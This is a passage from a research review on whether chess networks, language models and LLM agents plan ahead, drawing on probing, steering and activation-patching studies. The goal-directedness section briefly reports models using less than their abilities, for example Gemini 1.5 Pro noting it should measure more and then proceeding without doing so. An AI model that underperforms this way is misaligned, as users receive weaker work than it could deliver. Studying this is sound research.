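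Testers should therefore run their internal tests on failures as well as successes, and report how often the action follows the line the mechanism favours. They should also say whether they tested the policy network or the full engine. The full engine corrects more than half of the forgotten puzzles after searching just eight positions, so a failure that is common in the policy network may almost never appear in the engine's play.

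The final layer discards some good sacrifices, but it also corrects many bad choices. The network's output is by definition correct in all the solved puzzles, while the move read from layer 13 is correct in only 76.7% of them.

### How far puzzles represent ordinary play

Jenner and colleagues kept 22,500 puzzles, 2.5% of those they started with, and even the full collection is unusual because a puzzle has one winning move, while many positions in a real game have several reasonable ones. The researchers also used the weaker network to choose both the puzzles and the altered boards, and both times they favoured cases that simple rules would miss. This is a good way to find look-ahead if it exists, and they do not claim that the network uses it in every position. But the size of the effects is weak evidence of how much look-ahead contributes to an average move.

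Miłosz and colleagues found that a network can improve at puzzles while getting worse at whole games. They trained a strong Leela network further, using several methods, and measured both its puzzle score and its playing strength. Training on puzzles alone produced the largest tactical gains but lowered the network's rating by about 260 points. By the usual rating formula, it would score only about 18% against its former self.

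The same applies to the preference for safe play. A sacrifice that looks unsound usually is, so a network that avoids such sacrifices will do well in most games but badly on puzzles people chose for their surprising solutions.

Ordinary positions are harder to test than puzzles because they have no recorded best line. A tester could take random positions from games and find the third move the network expects by letting it choose moves for both sides. The tester would then cut the link in L12H12 from that move's target square to the first move's, cut an equally strong link elsewhere as a control, and count how often each cut changes the chosen move. A high count for the L12H12 link would show that look-ahead affects much more than puzzles, but a low count would not rule out look-ahead, because other heads carry similar information.

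## Testing whether language models plan the words they write

A chess puzzle comes with a recorded best line, so researchers know which later move to look for inside the network. Most writing has no equivalent, so researchers use the language model's own output instead. They let the model write, then train probes to predict its later words from earlier activations.

When Ma and Rui did this with general text, their probes became steadily less accurate with distance. Eight tokens ahead, they did no better than guessing from how common each token is. Rhyming couplets gave a different result. The rhyme word in the second line came eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than the probes for general text had managed at that distance. They also beat probes at the first token of the new line, by 11 percentage points in the smallest Gemma-3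 model and by 38 in the largest. (Gemma is a family of open models from Google.)

### How far ahead the information reaches

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, looked for information about story events rather than words. Four open models each wrote 500 long stories. Another model picked out 23,355 events and labelled each by whether it changed something within a character, between characters or in the world of the story. The researchers applied linear probes at the end of each event to predict the labels of events that the writing model had not yet begun. In all four models, the probes beat the base rates for at least the next four events.

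A reader can often make such predictions too, because some kinds of event tend to follow others. Jung and colleagues therefore trained the same kind of predictor on numerical summaries of the story so far, produced by a separate model. The probes on activations predicted the next event better than predictors trained on either of the main text summaries, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale where a perfect predictor scores 1. They had no significant advantage for later events, so their ability to predict those may only reflect how stories tend to go.

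Jung and colleagues also steered one of the models, OLMo, towards or away from events that change relationships. Strong steering moved the share of such events in the intended direction. Gemma did not respond this way, although its probes were about as accurate. The OLMo result doesn't show that the model had planned later events. The researchers steered at every token, so they could have changed each event as the model wrote it.

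Another way to study the horizon is to train models on tasks that need different amounts of look-ahead. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, did this with small models. They compressed all the activations from the prompt into one of a limited set of codes, A, and the activations that determine a later token into another code, B. They then measured the mutual information between the two:

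I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

This measure is zero if knowing one code doesn't help predict the other. In the task of continuing sentences from an artificial grammar, its value for the tenth token after the first was about a fifth of its value for the first. In the task of finding a path through a network of numbered nodes, it stayed high for later steps. For a path such as 1 → 11 → 8 → 2, the prompt activations contained more information about the third node than about the second.

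Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that this resembles working backward from the goal. But the third node is linked directly to the goal, so a model can find it by checking which nodes are linked to 2, without working out the rest of the path. The same shortcut might help explain their other main result. Each network had two correct paths and a decoy, and the prompt activations contained more information about the correct path that the model did not write than about the decoy. In models with ordinary training, they contained 7.6 times as much for short paths and 1.45 times as much for longer ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues use mutual information only for such comparisons, not as a direct measure of planning.

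### Why activations contain information about later words

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (2024), Wu, Morris and Levine distinguish two reasons why a model's activations might help it with later tokens. In *pre-caching*, the model computes something because it will help with later tokens, even if it doesn't help with the current one. *Breadcrumbs* are features the model computes for the current token that happen to help with later ones too.

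Training can produce pre-caching because a transformer reads its earlier activations when it predicts later tokens, so training can adjust the earlier computation to reduce later errors. Wu and colleagues blocked this with *myopic training*, which adjusts the computation at each token only to improve the prediction of the next one. A myopic model can still read its earlier activations, so it can use breadcrumbs, but its training doesn't reward pre-caching.

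They first tried this on an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. A small network received a random number x at each step. At 30% of steps it had to output the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers, and at the others it only had to repeat the current number. Calculating each sine when its number arrives is much easier than calculating all ten at once. The network's error was 0.003 with ordinary training and 1.03 with myopic training, which is not much better than the 1.26 it would get by always answering zero.

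The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters (connection strengths), and measured each version's error in predicting the next token. The error was 3.28 with ordinary training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a version that could see only the present token. Myopic training kept (5.33 − 3.40) / (5.33 − 3.28), or 94%, of the benefit of seeing earlier text, so breadcrumbs could account for most of what GPT-2's earlier activations contribute. Pre-caching became more important in larger models, but the largest tested had 2.8 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

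Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add another explanation, *circuit sharing*. A transformer uses the same weights at every token, so a computation it learned for one place in a text also runs in places where it has no use. They estimated how much each explanation contributed to a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello representing squares that don't affect the next move. Circuit sharing probably contributed more than pre-caching, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 9.9 compared with 0.6 to 3.1 in the same units. A probe could therefore find information that will matter later even if nothing in training encouraged the network to prepare for later moves.

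These explanations concern how a feature arises, and they don't correspond exactly to planning and improvisation. A model that writes "an" because it expects to write "accountant" next uses "accountant" to predict the current token, so myopic training could teach it to do this. By Wu and colleagues' definition, its "accountant" feature is a breadcrumb, even though the later word determines the earlier one. Conversely, a model might pre-cache the sound of a line's last word but not look for a rhyme until the end of the next line. To find out whether a model plans a word, researchers have to change its representation of that word and check whether the words before it change.

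### The "rabbit" couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In March 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported such an experiment on their model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They asked it for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They wanted to know when it had chosen "rabbit".

They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates the model's internal computations with features people can interpret, in this case 30 million of them. The researchers worked back from "rabbit" to trace which features had contributed to it. They found that important features were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and the "rabbit" features then contributed to the choice of the last word.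 The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, with features for the rhyme and for the meaning coming together at the last word.

Because the transcoder only approximates Haiku, the researchers tested this account by changing Haiku's own activations. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote that his hunger was "a powerful habit". When they also injected features for "green", which they had found in another poem, it tended to end the line with "green". They then tried the intervention at each token in turn, and it affected the last word only at the line break.

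The changes went beyond the last word. The "rabbit" features also promoted the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. In another poem, the first line ended in "light" and the model originally rhymed it with "night". With the "green" features injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The new line doesn't rhyme, but it leads naturally to "green", so the injected features must have influenced the earlier words. Changes to earlier words are much better evidence of backward planning than a change in the last word alone.

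In a random sample of 25 poems, Haiku ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. This measures how well the line break can control the line, not how often Haiku plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They suggest that the transcoder may have missed some features or that Haiku may not always plan. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active together, but the experiment doesn't show that Haiku worked out a line for each and chose the better one.

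Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to check the position experiment from start to finish, because the model and the transcoder are proprietary. Other researchers have therefore looked for the same behaviour in open models.

### The same couplet in a smaller model

Nainani and colleagues gave the "carrot" line to Gemma-2-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters. It wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The line rhymes well, but no feature met both of their conditions for planning. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only when the model was about to write the last word, where they combined with features for the sounds of the rhyme and for compulsion, as in "had to grab". Nainani and colleagues conclude that the model probably improvised, although they tested few poems and their features could have failed to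 capture a plan.

They also tested the model on 60 short programming tasks that it could solve, and found both planning and improvisation, sometimes for successive tokens in the same program. One task was to arrange a list of digits into the largest possible number. The model began its program with "digits" and then sorted them. Before it wrote "digits", a feature that promotes "sort" was active. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model began with "max" instead, never sorted the digits and failed the task. This is plausibly a plan, but a very short one, because "sort" comes almost immediately after "digits".

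Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to calculate the n-th tetrahedral number, n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6, and the researchers traced its plan to write the "2" back to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the task description. Such tasks are usually worded "find the n-th tetrahedral number". If this one was, the feature could not represent a plan for this formula, because the model processes text from left to right and the feature at "find" could not depend on the words after it. Suppressing the feature may only have disrupted how the model processed the task.

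### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The article "a" or "an" provides a cleaner test because the model has to choose it before writing the noun. Hanna and Ameisen gave Alibaba's Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". The two smallest models always chose "a", the 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, and the models of intermediate size scored in between. Not knowing the later word can't fully explain the failures, because in a similar task smaller models could work out how many dogs were left but still wrote phrases such as "there are 1 dog".

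Hanna and Ameisen then changed the features that represented the planned noun. Where a model had succeeded, setting these features to zero made "an" less likely. Where it had failed, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while multiplying random features did not help. The changes had almost no effect when "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default and the model can choose "a" without representing the noun.

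Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the "accountant" feature promotes "an" directly, because the two words often occur together, by boosting the feature while holding all the others fixed. The effect was much weaker, so the feature seems to work largely through other features, including some that promote "an". The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single long word. They reply that the same mechanism appears when the model chooses "is" before "1 dog left", which it is less likely to treat as a unit. A Spanish version of the test, with "el" and "la", was less successful.

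Maar and colleagues got similar results by steering models at the question mark of questions with one-word answers. For each of 20 pairs of nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", they calculated the average difference in activations between questions that suggest one noun and those that suggest the other. Adding this difference to a question about eyes made the model more likely to answer "heart" and to use "a" instead of "an". This happened in all 23 models they tested, some with only 1 billion parameters. The finding is consistent with the failures of small Qwen-3 models, because a model can shift towards the right article without choosing it reliably. But the added difference may also contain a direct push towards "a". Hanna and Ameisen's experiment with fixed features controls for this better.

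### Where open models store the rhyme

Maar and colleagues used the same kind of steering on couplets. For each of ten groups of rhyming words, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines that ended in that rhyme. They then took the difference between two groups' averages, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it to the model's activations at a single token. For a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma 2 9B ended the second line with "where true joy will sing" without steering, and with "bathed in a golden light" when steered towards words like "night".

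When the researchers steered at the last word of the first line, nearly all the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. This result is only weak evidence of planning, because steering there changes the word the model has to rhyme with. Suppose the first line ends in "wing". A model that improvises uses its representation of "wing" to choose a rhyme when it reaches the end of the second line. If steering has made that representation more like that of "light", the model will rhyme with "light" even without a plan.

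Steering at the line break is more informative because it doesn't change the representation of the last word. It had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it also changed the words leading up to the rhyme, much as steering at the last word did.

Ma and Rui tested 14 models with activation patching and found the same pattern. They used five pairs of couplets whose first lines differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". For four of the models, the table shows how often patching one token in every layer switched the second line to the other rhyme.

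| Model | Patching the last word | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

In Gemma-3-27B, the position that controls the rhyme shifts from the last word to the line break at around layer 30 of 62. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads. Passing the other rhyme through these heads alone changed the rhyme in 57% of lines, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activations at the line break in the best single layer. Doing the same with random sets of heads had no effect. The exact rates are uncertain because the test used only five pairs of couplets, but the contrast with the other models is very large.

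Even in Gemma-3-27B, patching doesn't show that the model has chosen a particular word by the line break. The heads might only copy the sound of the first line's last word, leaving the model to choose a rhyme later. The Haiku experiment gives stronger evidence of a particular choice because the features stood for specific words, "rabbit" and "habit".

### A test that doesn't depend on features

Jacopin tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When a poem stopped just before its final rhyme, suppressing one rhyme and injecting another had an effect only at or next to the end of the prompt, not at earlier line breaks. But the model had nothing left to plan when only the rhyme remained, so Jacopin also stopped poems at the line break before the last line and steered the model there.

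In Gemma 2 2B, this made the injected word the *first* word of the line in 703 of 720 lines, compared with none without steering. One typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out", where "around" is the injected word and "out" is the rhyme the poem called for. The steering was strong enough to determine the next word, but its effect did not last until the end of the line. The number of lines ending in the injected rhyme did rise from 21 to 38, but only from 17 to 23 after Jacopin excluded lines that ended in the injected word itself, and that smaller rise could easily be chance.

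All these interventions relied on features, and Jacopin might have chosen the wrong ones. A final test on Gemma 2 2B avoided this problem by using activation patching on pairs of poems. Up to the last line break, the poems in each pair differed only in the word just before it, which set the rhyme. Jacopin replaced all the activations at the line break of one poem with those from the other and let the model write the last line. That line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

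Without patching, Gemma 2 2B used its own poem's rhyme in only 357 of the 1,260 lines, or 28%. Even so, hundreds of lines should have changed if patching had transferred a plan for the rhyme, and Jacopin estimates that the test could have detected a change in as few as 1.4% of lines. The result is therefore strong evidence that the line break does not control the rhyme in this model. It doesn't rule out an earlier choice stored elsewhere, because the model could still read the original last word.

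Jacopin considers three explanations. The models may be too small, they may store plans in a form that the features miss, or they may improvise, choosing the rhyme only when it is due. The patching result makes the second explanation less likely. Jacopin regards improvisation as the simplest explanation but does not claim to have proved it, since the evidence for it is a failure to find a plan.

### Whether the words lead up to the rhyme

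A representation may control a line's rhyme without shaping the words that lead up to it, so Hanna and Ameisen tested for both effects in Qwen-3. At the end of the first line, they suppressed the features for the original rhyme and strengthened those for a different one. The 14-billion-parameter model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, while it normally rhymes about 60% of the time. The words before the rhyme also changed.

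To see whether the new words suited the new rhyme, they removed the last word of the line and let the model complete it, still steering it towards the new rhyme. They did the same with the line the model had written without steering. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme in both cases, so the words written under steering had not made that rhyme noticeably more likely.

The traced features suggest this is because the model begins the second line with little planning. As the line nears its end, features that detect this become active, and attention heads retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. The model then looks for a word that fits.

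Maar and colleagues found more preparation with their gap-filling test, in which the model supplies a line's last word without steering and without seeing the first line. All 23 models produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering led models to the new rhyme almost as often as ordinary lines led them to the original one.

Maar and colleagues tested whether the words favour a rhyme when the model has no other clue to it, whereas Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the words help a model that is already being steered towards the rhyme. If steering lets the model find a rhyme after almost any line, the words can add little, and the second test will miss weak preparation.

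A line can also pass the first test when only its last few words prepare for the rhyme. One of Maar and colleagues' steered lines ends in "sun and rain", and "rain" is a very likely word after "sun and" whatever came before. They found two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B that carried 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four examples, and these heads usually mattered towards the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen likewise found a few cases in Qwen-3 where a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they activated such features in ordinary stories, the larger models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word. Both studies therefore suggest that these models prepare for a rhyme over a phrase much more often than over a whole line.

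### Why the studies seem to disagree

| Study | Models | Test | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Suppress and inject features for words at the line break | Plans the rhyme word and writes towards it in some poems |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Suppress features that promote a later word | Improvises the "carrot" couplet; plans some code |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steer the rhyme or answer at one token | Later words affect earlier ones in all; clear effect at the line break in two sizes of Gemma |
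| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Suppress and boost features for a noun or rhyme | Plans "an" before a noun; little backward planning in couplets |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion | Patch activations between couplets | Line break controls the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6 to 2.6 billion; patching in Gemma 2 2B only | Steer features, then patch the line break | Line break does not control the rhyme |

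Much of the disagreement disappears when we compare results for the same site. Maar and colleagues call planning universal because their steering works at the end of the first line in every model. At the line break, they found a clear effect in only two models: Gemma 3 27B, where Ma and Rui's results agree, and Gemma 2 9B, which Ma and Rui did not test. Jacopin's result for Gemma 2 2B is also consistent with theirs, since their steering at the line break had no pronounced effect in that model.

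Size explains some of what remains. The clearest failures come from models with about 2 billion parameters, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning improved with size within Qwen-3. But size can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-3.1-70B has no causal site at the line break, while the smaller Gemma 2 9B has one. Ma and Rui point out that Gemma-3 processes a comma and the line break after it as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one. A separate token might be a convenient place to store the rhyme. But tokenization can't be the full explanation either, because smaller Gemma-3 models split the text in the same way without using the line break.

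The results also depend on which features a study uses. When Jacopin replaced one injected feature with another in a small Qwen-3 model, the largest increase in the target word's probability went from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. The probability was still below 1% because it had started so low. A study that relies on a few features can therefore miss an effect or make a tiny one look large. The choice of features could explain why Nainani and colleagues found no plan in their couplet, but it can't explain the patching results, which don't involve features.

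### Which claims survive

The best-supported claim is that language models sometimes use a word they have not yet written to choose the word before it. Two research groups found this in how models choose articles, such as "a" or "an". They used different methods on different sets of models, and Hanna and Ameisen ruled out the most obvious alternative explanations. The planned word is usually only a word or two ahead.

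There is also good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses some rhyme words before it begins a line and writes towards them. Among the open models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B come closest to this, because changing the line break affects both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. Most of the open models seem to look back at the first line's last word when they need it, so the evidence does not support the claim that language models in general choose a rhyme at the line break. Far stronger models have appeared since these experiments, and they may plan further ahead.

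None of the rhyme experiments changed how suitable the planned word was, so they don't test for goal dependence. A tester could adapt outcome devaluation by instructing Haiku not to mention animals in the "carrot" couplet. If Haiku's choice depends on what the poem now requires, its "rabbit" features should weaken at the line break and its "habit" features should become dominant, so the line should change from the first few words onward. If Haiku instead wrote "His hunger was like a starving" and only then switched to another ending, it would have planned a word without accounting for whether that word was still acceptable.

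## Testing language-model agents that act step by step

A language model becomes an agent when a program connects it to an environment, such as a web browser or a maze. At each step the program describes the situation in text, the model writes some reasoning and names an action, and the program carries it out. A tester can change the agent's goal by editing the prompt, as in EVOKE's goal pairs. The agent may also write out part of its plan, which the tester can read and edit.

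Failure is harder to interpret. An agent that wanders around a maze may not be trying to reach the exit, or it may be trying but navigating poorly. It may also have goals from its training that the prompt doesn't mention, such as finishing quickly.

Most of the agents described here run on small open models, because researchers need access to the activations. These models are far weaker than frontier models (the most capable at a given time), so their failures do not show what frontier models can do.

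### Comparing an agent's moves with the best route

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, in grids of 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares. The agent saw the whole grid as text symbols and had to reach the goal in as few moves as possible. The researchers used a standard search algorithm to find the shortest routes, then measured what share of the agent's moves lay on one. The share was 100% in grids without inner walls but only 66.6% in the most maze-like grids.

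The researchers then mirrored the grids, rotated them, swapped rows with columns, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference. An agent with a habit of heading right and down would have done much worse on some of the changed grids. But a rule such as "step to the open square nearest the goal" works just as well in a mirrored grid, and it also fails more often when there are more walls.

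A test with a key is more informative. In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. Another set had no door, so the visible key was useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17% of runs. About 3% of the agent's moves were non-optimal, and 75% of those headed towards the key. When a grid had two equally short routes and a useless key lay on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3% of runs.

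The drop from 100% to 17% suggests that the agent's choice depends on what the key is worth, much as in outcome devaluation. But removing the door also opens a more direct route, so an agent that simply heads for the goal would show a similar drop. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the remaining 17% comes from training text in which keys mean progress in a game. The prompt might also explain the 17%, because it described how keys and doors work even when the grid had no door. A tester could check this by removing those lines.

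### What the activations contain before and after reasoning

The researchers recorded the agent's activations at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and again just before it named its action. To see what the agent represented, they trained probes on these activations to predict what was on each square. In 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe was right for 39.1% of squares and a small neural network for 75.7%. The network's predicted positions for the agent and the goal were less than two squares off on average, even in the largest grids. Its overall accuracy fell from about 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it.

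Another probe had to predict the agent's next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't build a plausible route from its own earlier guesses. It got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after. It got all of the first five moves right 7.3% of the time before the reasoning and less often after. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the agent's representations from the layout and the longer route to the next move.

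Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but routes often run straight, so a probe with access to only the rough direction of the goal would do much better. A probe trained on just the positions of the agent and the goal would have been a fairer comparison.

The researchers also checked whether moves that were wrong in the real grid were right on the map they had decoded from the agent's activations. On average, 57.9% were, which they take as a sign that many failures come from a poor map and not from the lack of a goal. However, if the agent were following the decoded map, more of its moves should be right on that map than in the real grid. Instead, about 87% of all moves were right in the real grid, compared with 82.5% on the decoded map.

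The researchers tested the agent with activation patching, using pairs of 7 × 7 grids in which the agent or the goal had moved, so that the right moves differed. They copied activations from one grid's run into the other's, at one of three layers and one of four groups of tokens. None of the 456 single-layer patches changed the action. Patching every layer at once did change it, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the action. But the first is close to replacing the grid and the second is close to replacing the answer, so neither reveals much about how the agent gets from the grid to an action.

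The study shows that information about the grid and the coming moves is present, but not that the agent uses the decoded map or plan to choose a move, or that it compares routes. The failed patches don't show that the agent ignores its map either, because later layers can read the original grid again from other tokens.

The models' lack of skill also limited the study. When part of the grid was hidden, GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a frontier model, avoided the walls but made the other mistakes, so the researchers left partially hidden grids for later work.

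### Better moves that the agent represents but does not make

*Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied hidden 5 × 5 grids. The agent saw only the four squares next to it, but the prompt listed everything it had seen so far. An agent running on Qwen2.5-7B reached the goal on only 12.6% of maps and often walked back and forth between the same squares.

For each possible move, the researchers calculated the remaining distance to the goal, treating unseen squares as open. They trained a linear probe to predict these distances from the activations at the end of the prompt. They then compared the probe's top-ranked move with the move the agent chose.

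| Model | Agent right | Agent wrong, probe right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4% | 58.3% | 0.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 62.3% | 37.5% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.2% | 34.2% | 1.6% |

The percentages are shares of all grid states tested. In the states where the agent chose a worse move, the probe identified the best one at least 95% of the time. The gap resembles the one in Leela's network, which ranks some winning moves first in its middle layers but then chooses others. Luo and colleagues found a similar but less one-sided gap in a simulated web shop, where the probe had to identify the better of two products to click on.

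The distance probe may have partly computed the distances itself from the map in the agent's activations, so its results don't show that the agent knows the better move and ignores it. The researchers trained the probe on the correct distances, and a separate probe could recover every square of the known map from the activations in 72% to 80% of states. The distance probe did beat a rule that measures distance while ignoring walls, including where the agent had to take a detour. Training the same probe on the raw map would be a stricter comparison.

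Even if the network does calculate the distances, they are values that guide the agent only if they affect its choices. Luo and colleagues first tested this by pushing the activations in the direction that the probe uses to read distance, which had little effect on the agent's preferences. They then tried a method they call Natural Value Transport, which works as follows in the grid:

1. Take two prompts that are identical except that one marks a certain square as open and the other marks it as blocked.
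2. Record the difference in activations, Δh, and the difference in the four decoded distances, Δv.
3. Over many such pairs, fit a matrix B so that BΔv is as close as possible to Δh.
4. During a run, choose a change δv that makes the probe's preferred move look shorter and the agent's own move look longer, then add αBδv to the activations, where α sets the strength.

The probe's direction efficiently changes the probe's reading, while B captures how the network's activations change when a new wall changes the distances. Edits made with B shifted the agent's preferences more consistently than edits made with the probe's direction or with random directions of the same size, mainly in later layers. On 100 new maps, these edits raised the success rate from 14% to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 58% to 64% for GPT-OSS-20B and from 59% to 68% for Qwen2.5-32B. With so few maps, the two smaller gains could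 be due to chance.

These results show that a tester can guide the agent with information from its own activations. They are weaker evidence that the agent has values it fails to use, because the favoured move came from a probe trained on correct answers. The paired prompts differ in a wall as well as in the distances, so the edit may simply signal to the network that a path is blocked.

A devaluation test would help here. The prompt could say that the old goal is now worthless and that another square matters instead. If the probe still ranks moves by their distance to the old goal, it is measuring spatial layout, whereas if its ranking switches to the new goal, it is measuring something closer to value.

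### Scoring goal-directedness from behaviour

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate lack of skill from lack of effort. They compare an agent's score with the score it could reach if it made full use of its abilities:

GD = (R_actual − R_random) / (R_capable − R_random)

Each R is an average score. R_random is the score from acting at random, and R_capable is the score estimated from how well the agent does each part of the task separately. A GD of 1 means the agent uses its abilities fully, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

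In one task, the agent has to choose two blocks that make the tallest possible tower. It can measure each block any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time. To estimate R_capable, the researchers ask the agent only to measure a single block, and they record its errors. They then simulate a builder that makes errors of this size and stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the simulated ones 18 cm and the agent's own 17 cm. The agent's GD is then (17 − 15) / (18 − 15), or 0.67. If another agent measured less accurately, so that its simulated towers averaged only 17 cm, it would get a GD of 1 for building towers of the same 17 cm average.

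Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was only part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking any. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to eliminate the shortfall. All the models date from early 2025 or before.

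The score assumes that the agent understands how the parts of the task fit together. If the agent doesn't, a low score may reflect poor planning. An agent may also score low because it is pursuing another goal, such as keeping its answers short.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach. They treat an agent as goal-directed to the extent that a utility function (a number for how good each outcome is) predicts what it does. For a known utility function U, their measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, comes to:

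MEG(π) = max over β of E [ Σ ( ln π_β(d | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here π is the agent's policy, and the sum runs over its decisions, each with n options. The term π_β(d | s) is the probability that a simulated agent pursuing U would choose d in situation s. The number β sets how reliably the simulated agent pursues U, and at β = 0 it acts at random. The expectation E is an average over what the real agent does.

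Their example is a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right and walks towards it 80% of the time. Cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1. The model of a cheese-seeking mouse that best predicts this behaviour also goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, so the average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always walks towards the cheese has an MEG of 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

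Neither measure separates planning from a well-trained habit, because both depend only on what the agent does in the situations tested. A mouse with a fixed response to each position of the cheese also gets 0.69. All five agents in the two-room example get the same score, because they always go Left. A builder that measures every block ten times by rote and stacks the two with the highest averages could get a GD of 1.

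Recalculating the scores after a devaluation would separate some of these agents, but not all. MEG gives the same score to an agent that always takes the worst option as to one that always takes the best, because both are equally predictable. When the value of food falls to 0, the agent with cached values still goes Left, always gets the worse outcome and scores 0.69 again. MacDermott and colleagues mention a version of MEG that gives a negative score to agents that do worse than chance, and a tester should use that version.

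### Editing a written plan

An agent may write "fetch the key, then open the door" and then do that. The plan may have caused the actions, or the agent may have chosen them before writing it. A tester can find out by changing the written plan, keeping the situation the same, and seeing whether the actions change.

An edit near the end of the reasoning may come after the choice it is meant to influence. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) interrupted GPT-OSS-20B at many points in its reasoning about a key-and-door grid and made it choose a move. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the reasoning stated a clear choice, the preference almost always settled before that statement, by a median of 523 tokens.

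The researchers then gave the agent the prompt from one decision and part of its reasoning from another, where it had chosen a different move. The agent gave the move from the transplanted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and the move it had originally chosen for that prompt 13% to 17%. Adding one sentence stating that the agent's second choice was correct also usually changed its preference. It did so in every case where the agent gave its eventual move a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the preference in only 9.6% of cases.

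Editing activations near the end of the reasoning worked much less well. Steering towards a chosen move succeeded 3.6% of the time, the same as steering in a random direction. So the written text strongly influences the action, but a sentence that names the correct move is close to an instruction, which an agent could follow without working out where any move leads.

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) comes closer to testing the reasoning itself. Its agents had to move unlocked files to an archive without touching locked ones. Background events sometimes switched a file between locked and unlocked. The agents learned which file had changed but not whether it was now locked, so they had to work out its current state from the history.

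The researchers made pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked at the start, then swapped the reasoning the agent had written for each. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file in 114 pairs when the prompt included the reasoning it had written for the locked version. It moved the file in 43 of them when that reasoning was replaced with what it had written for the unlocked version, even though the prompt still contained the correct history.

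In one control, replacing the reasoning with the same number of dots removed its benefit, so the extra computing time alone doesn't explain it. In another, changing only the statements about the lock changed the action in just one pair. The agent seems to follow the conclusion of its reasoning without checking whether the stated facts support it. A better test of planning would change a fact, delete everything after it and let the agent finish the reasoning. If the agent uses the written facts to plan, it should reach a new conclusion.

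Old plans can also act like cached values. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then an event locked it. When Qwen3-8B had to act without new reasoning, it moved the locked file in 10 cases without its notes and in 31 with them. With both the notes and new reasoning, it still moved the file in 21. A tester who keeps an agent's old plans in the prompt should change the situation after the agent writes them and check whether the agent revises its plans.

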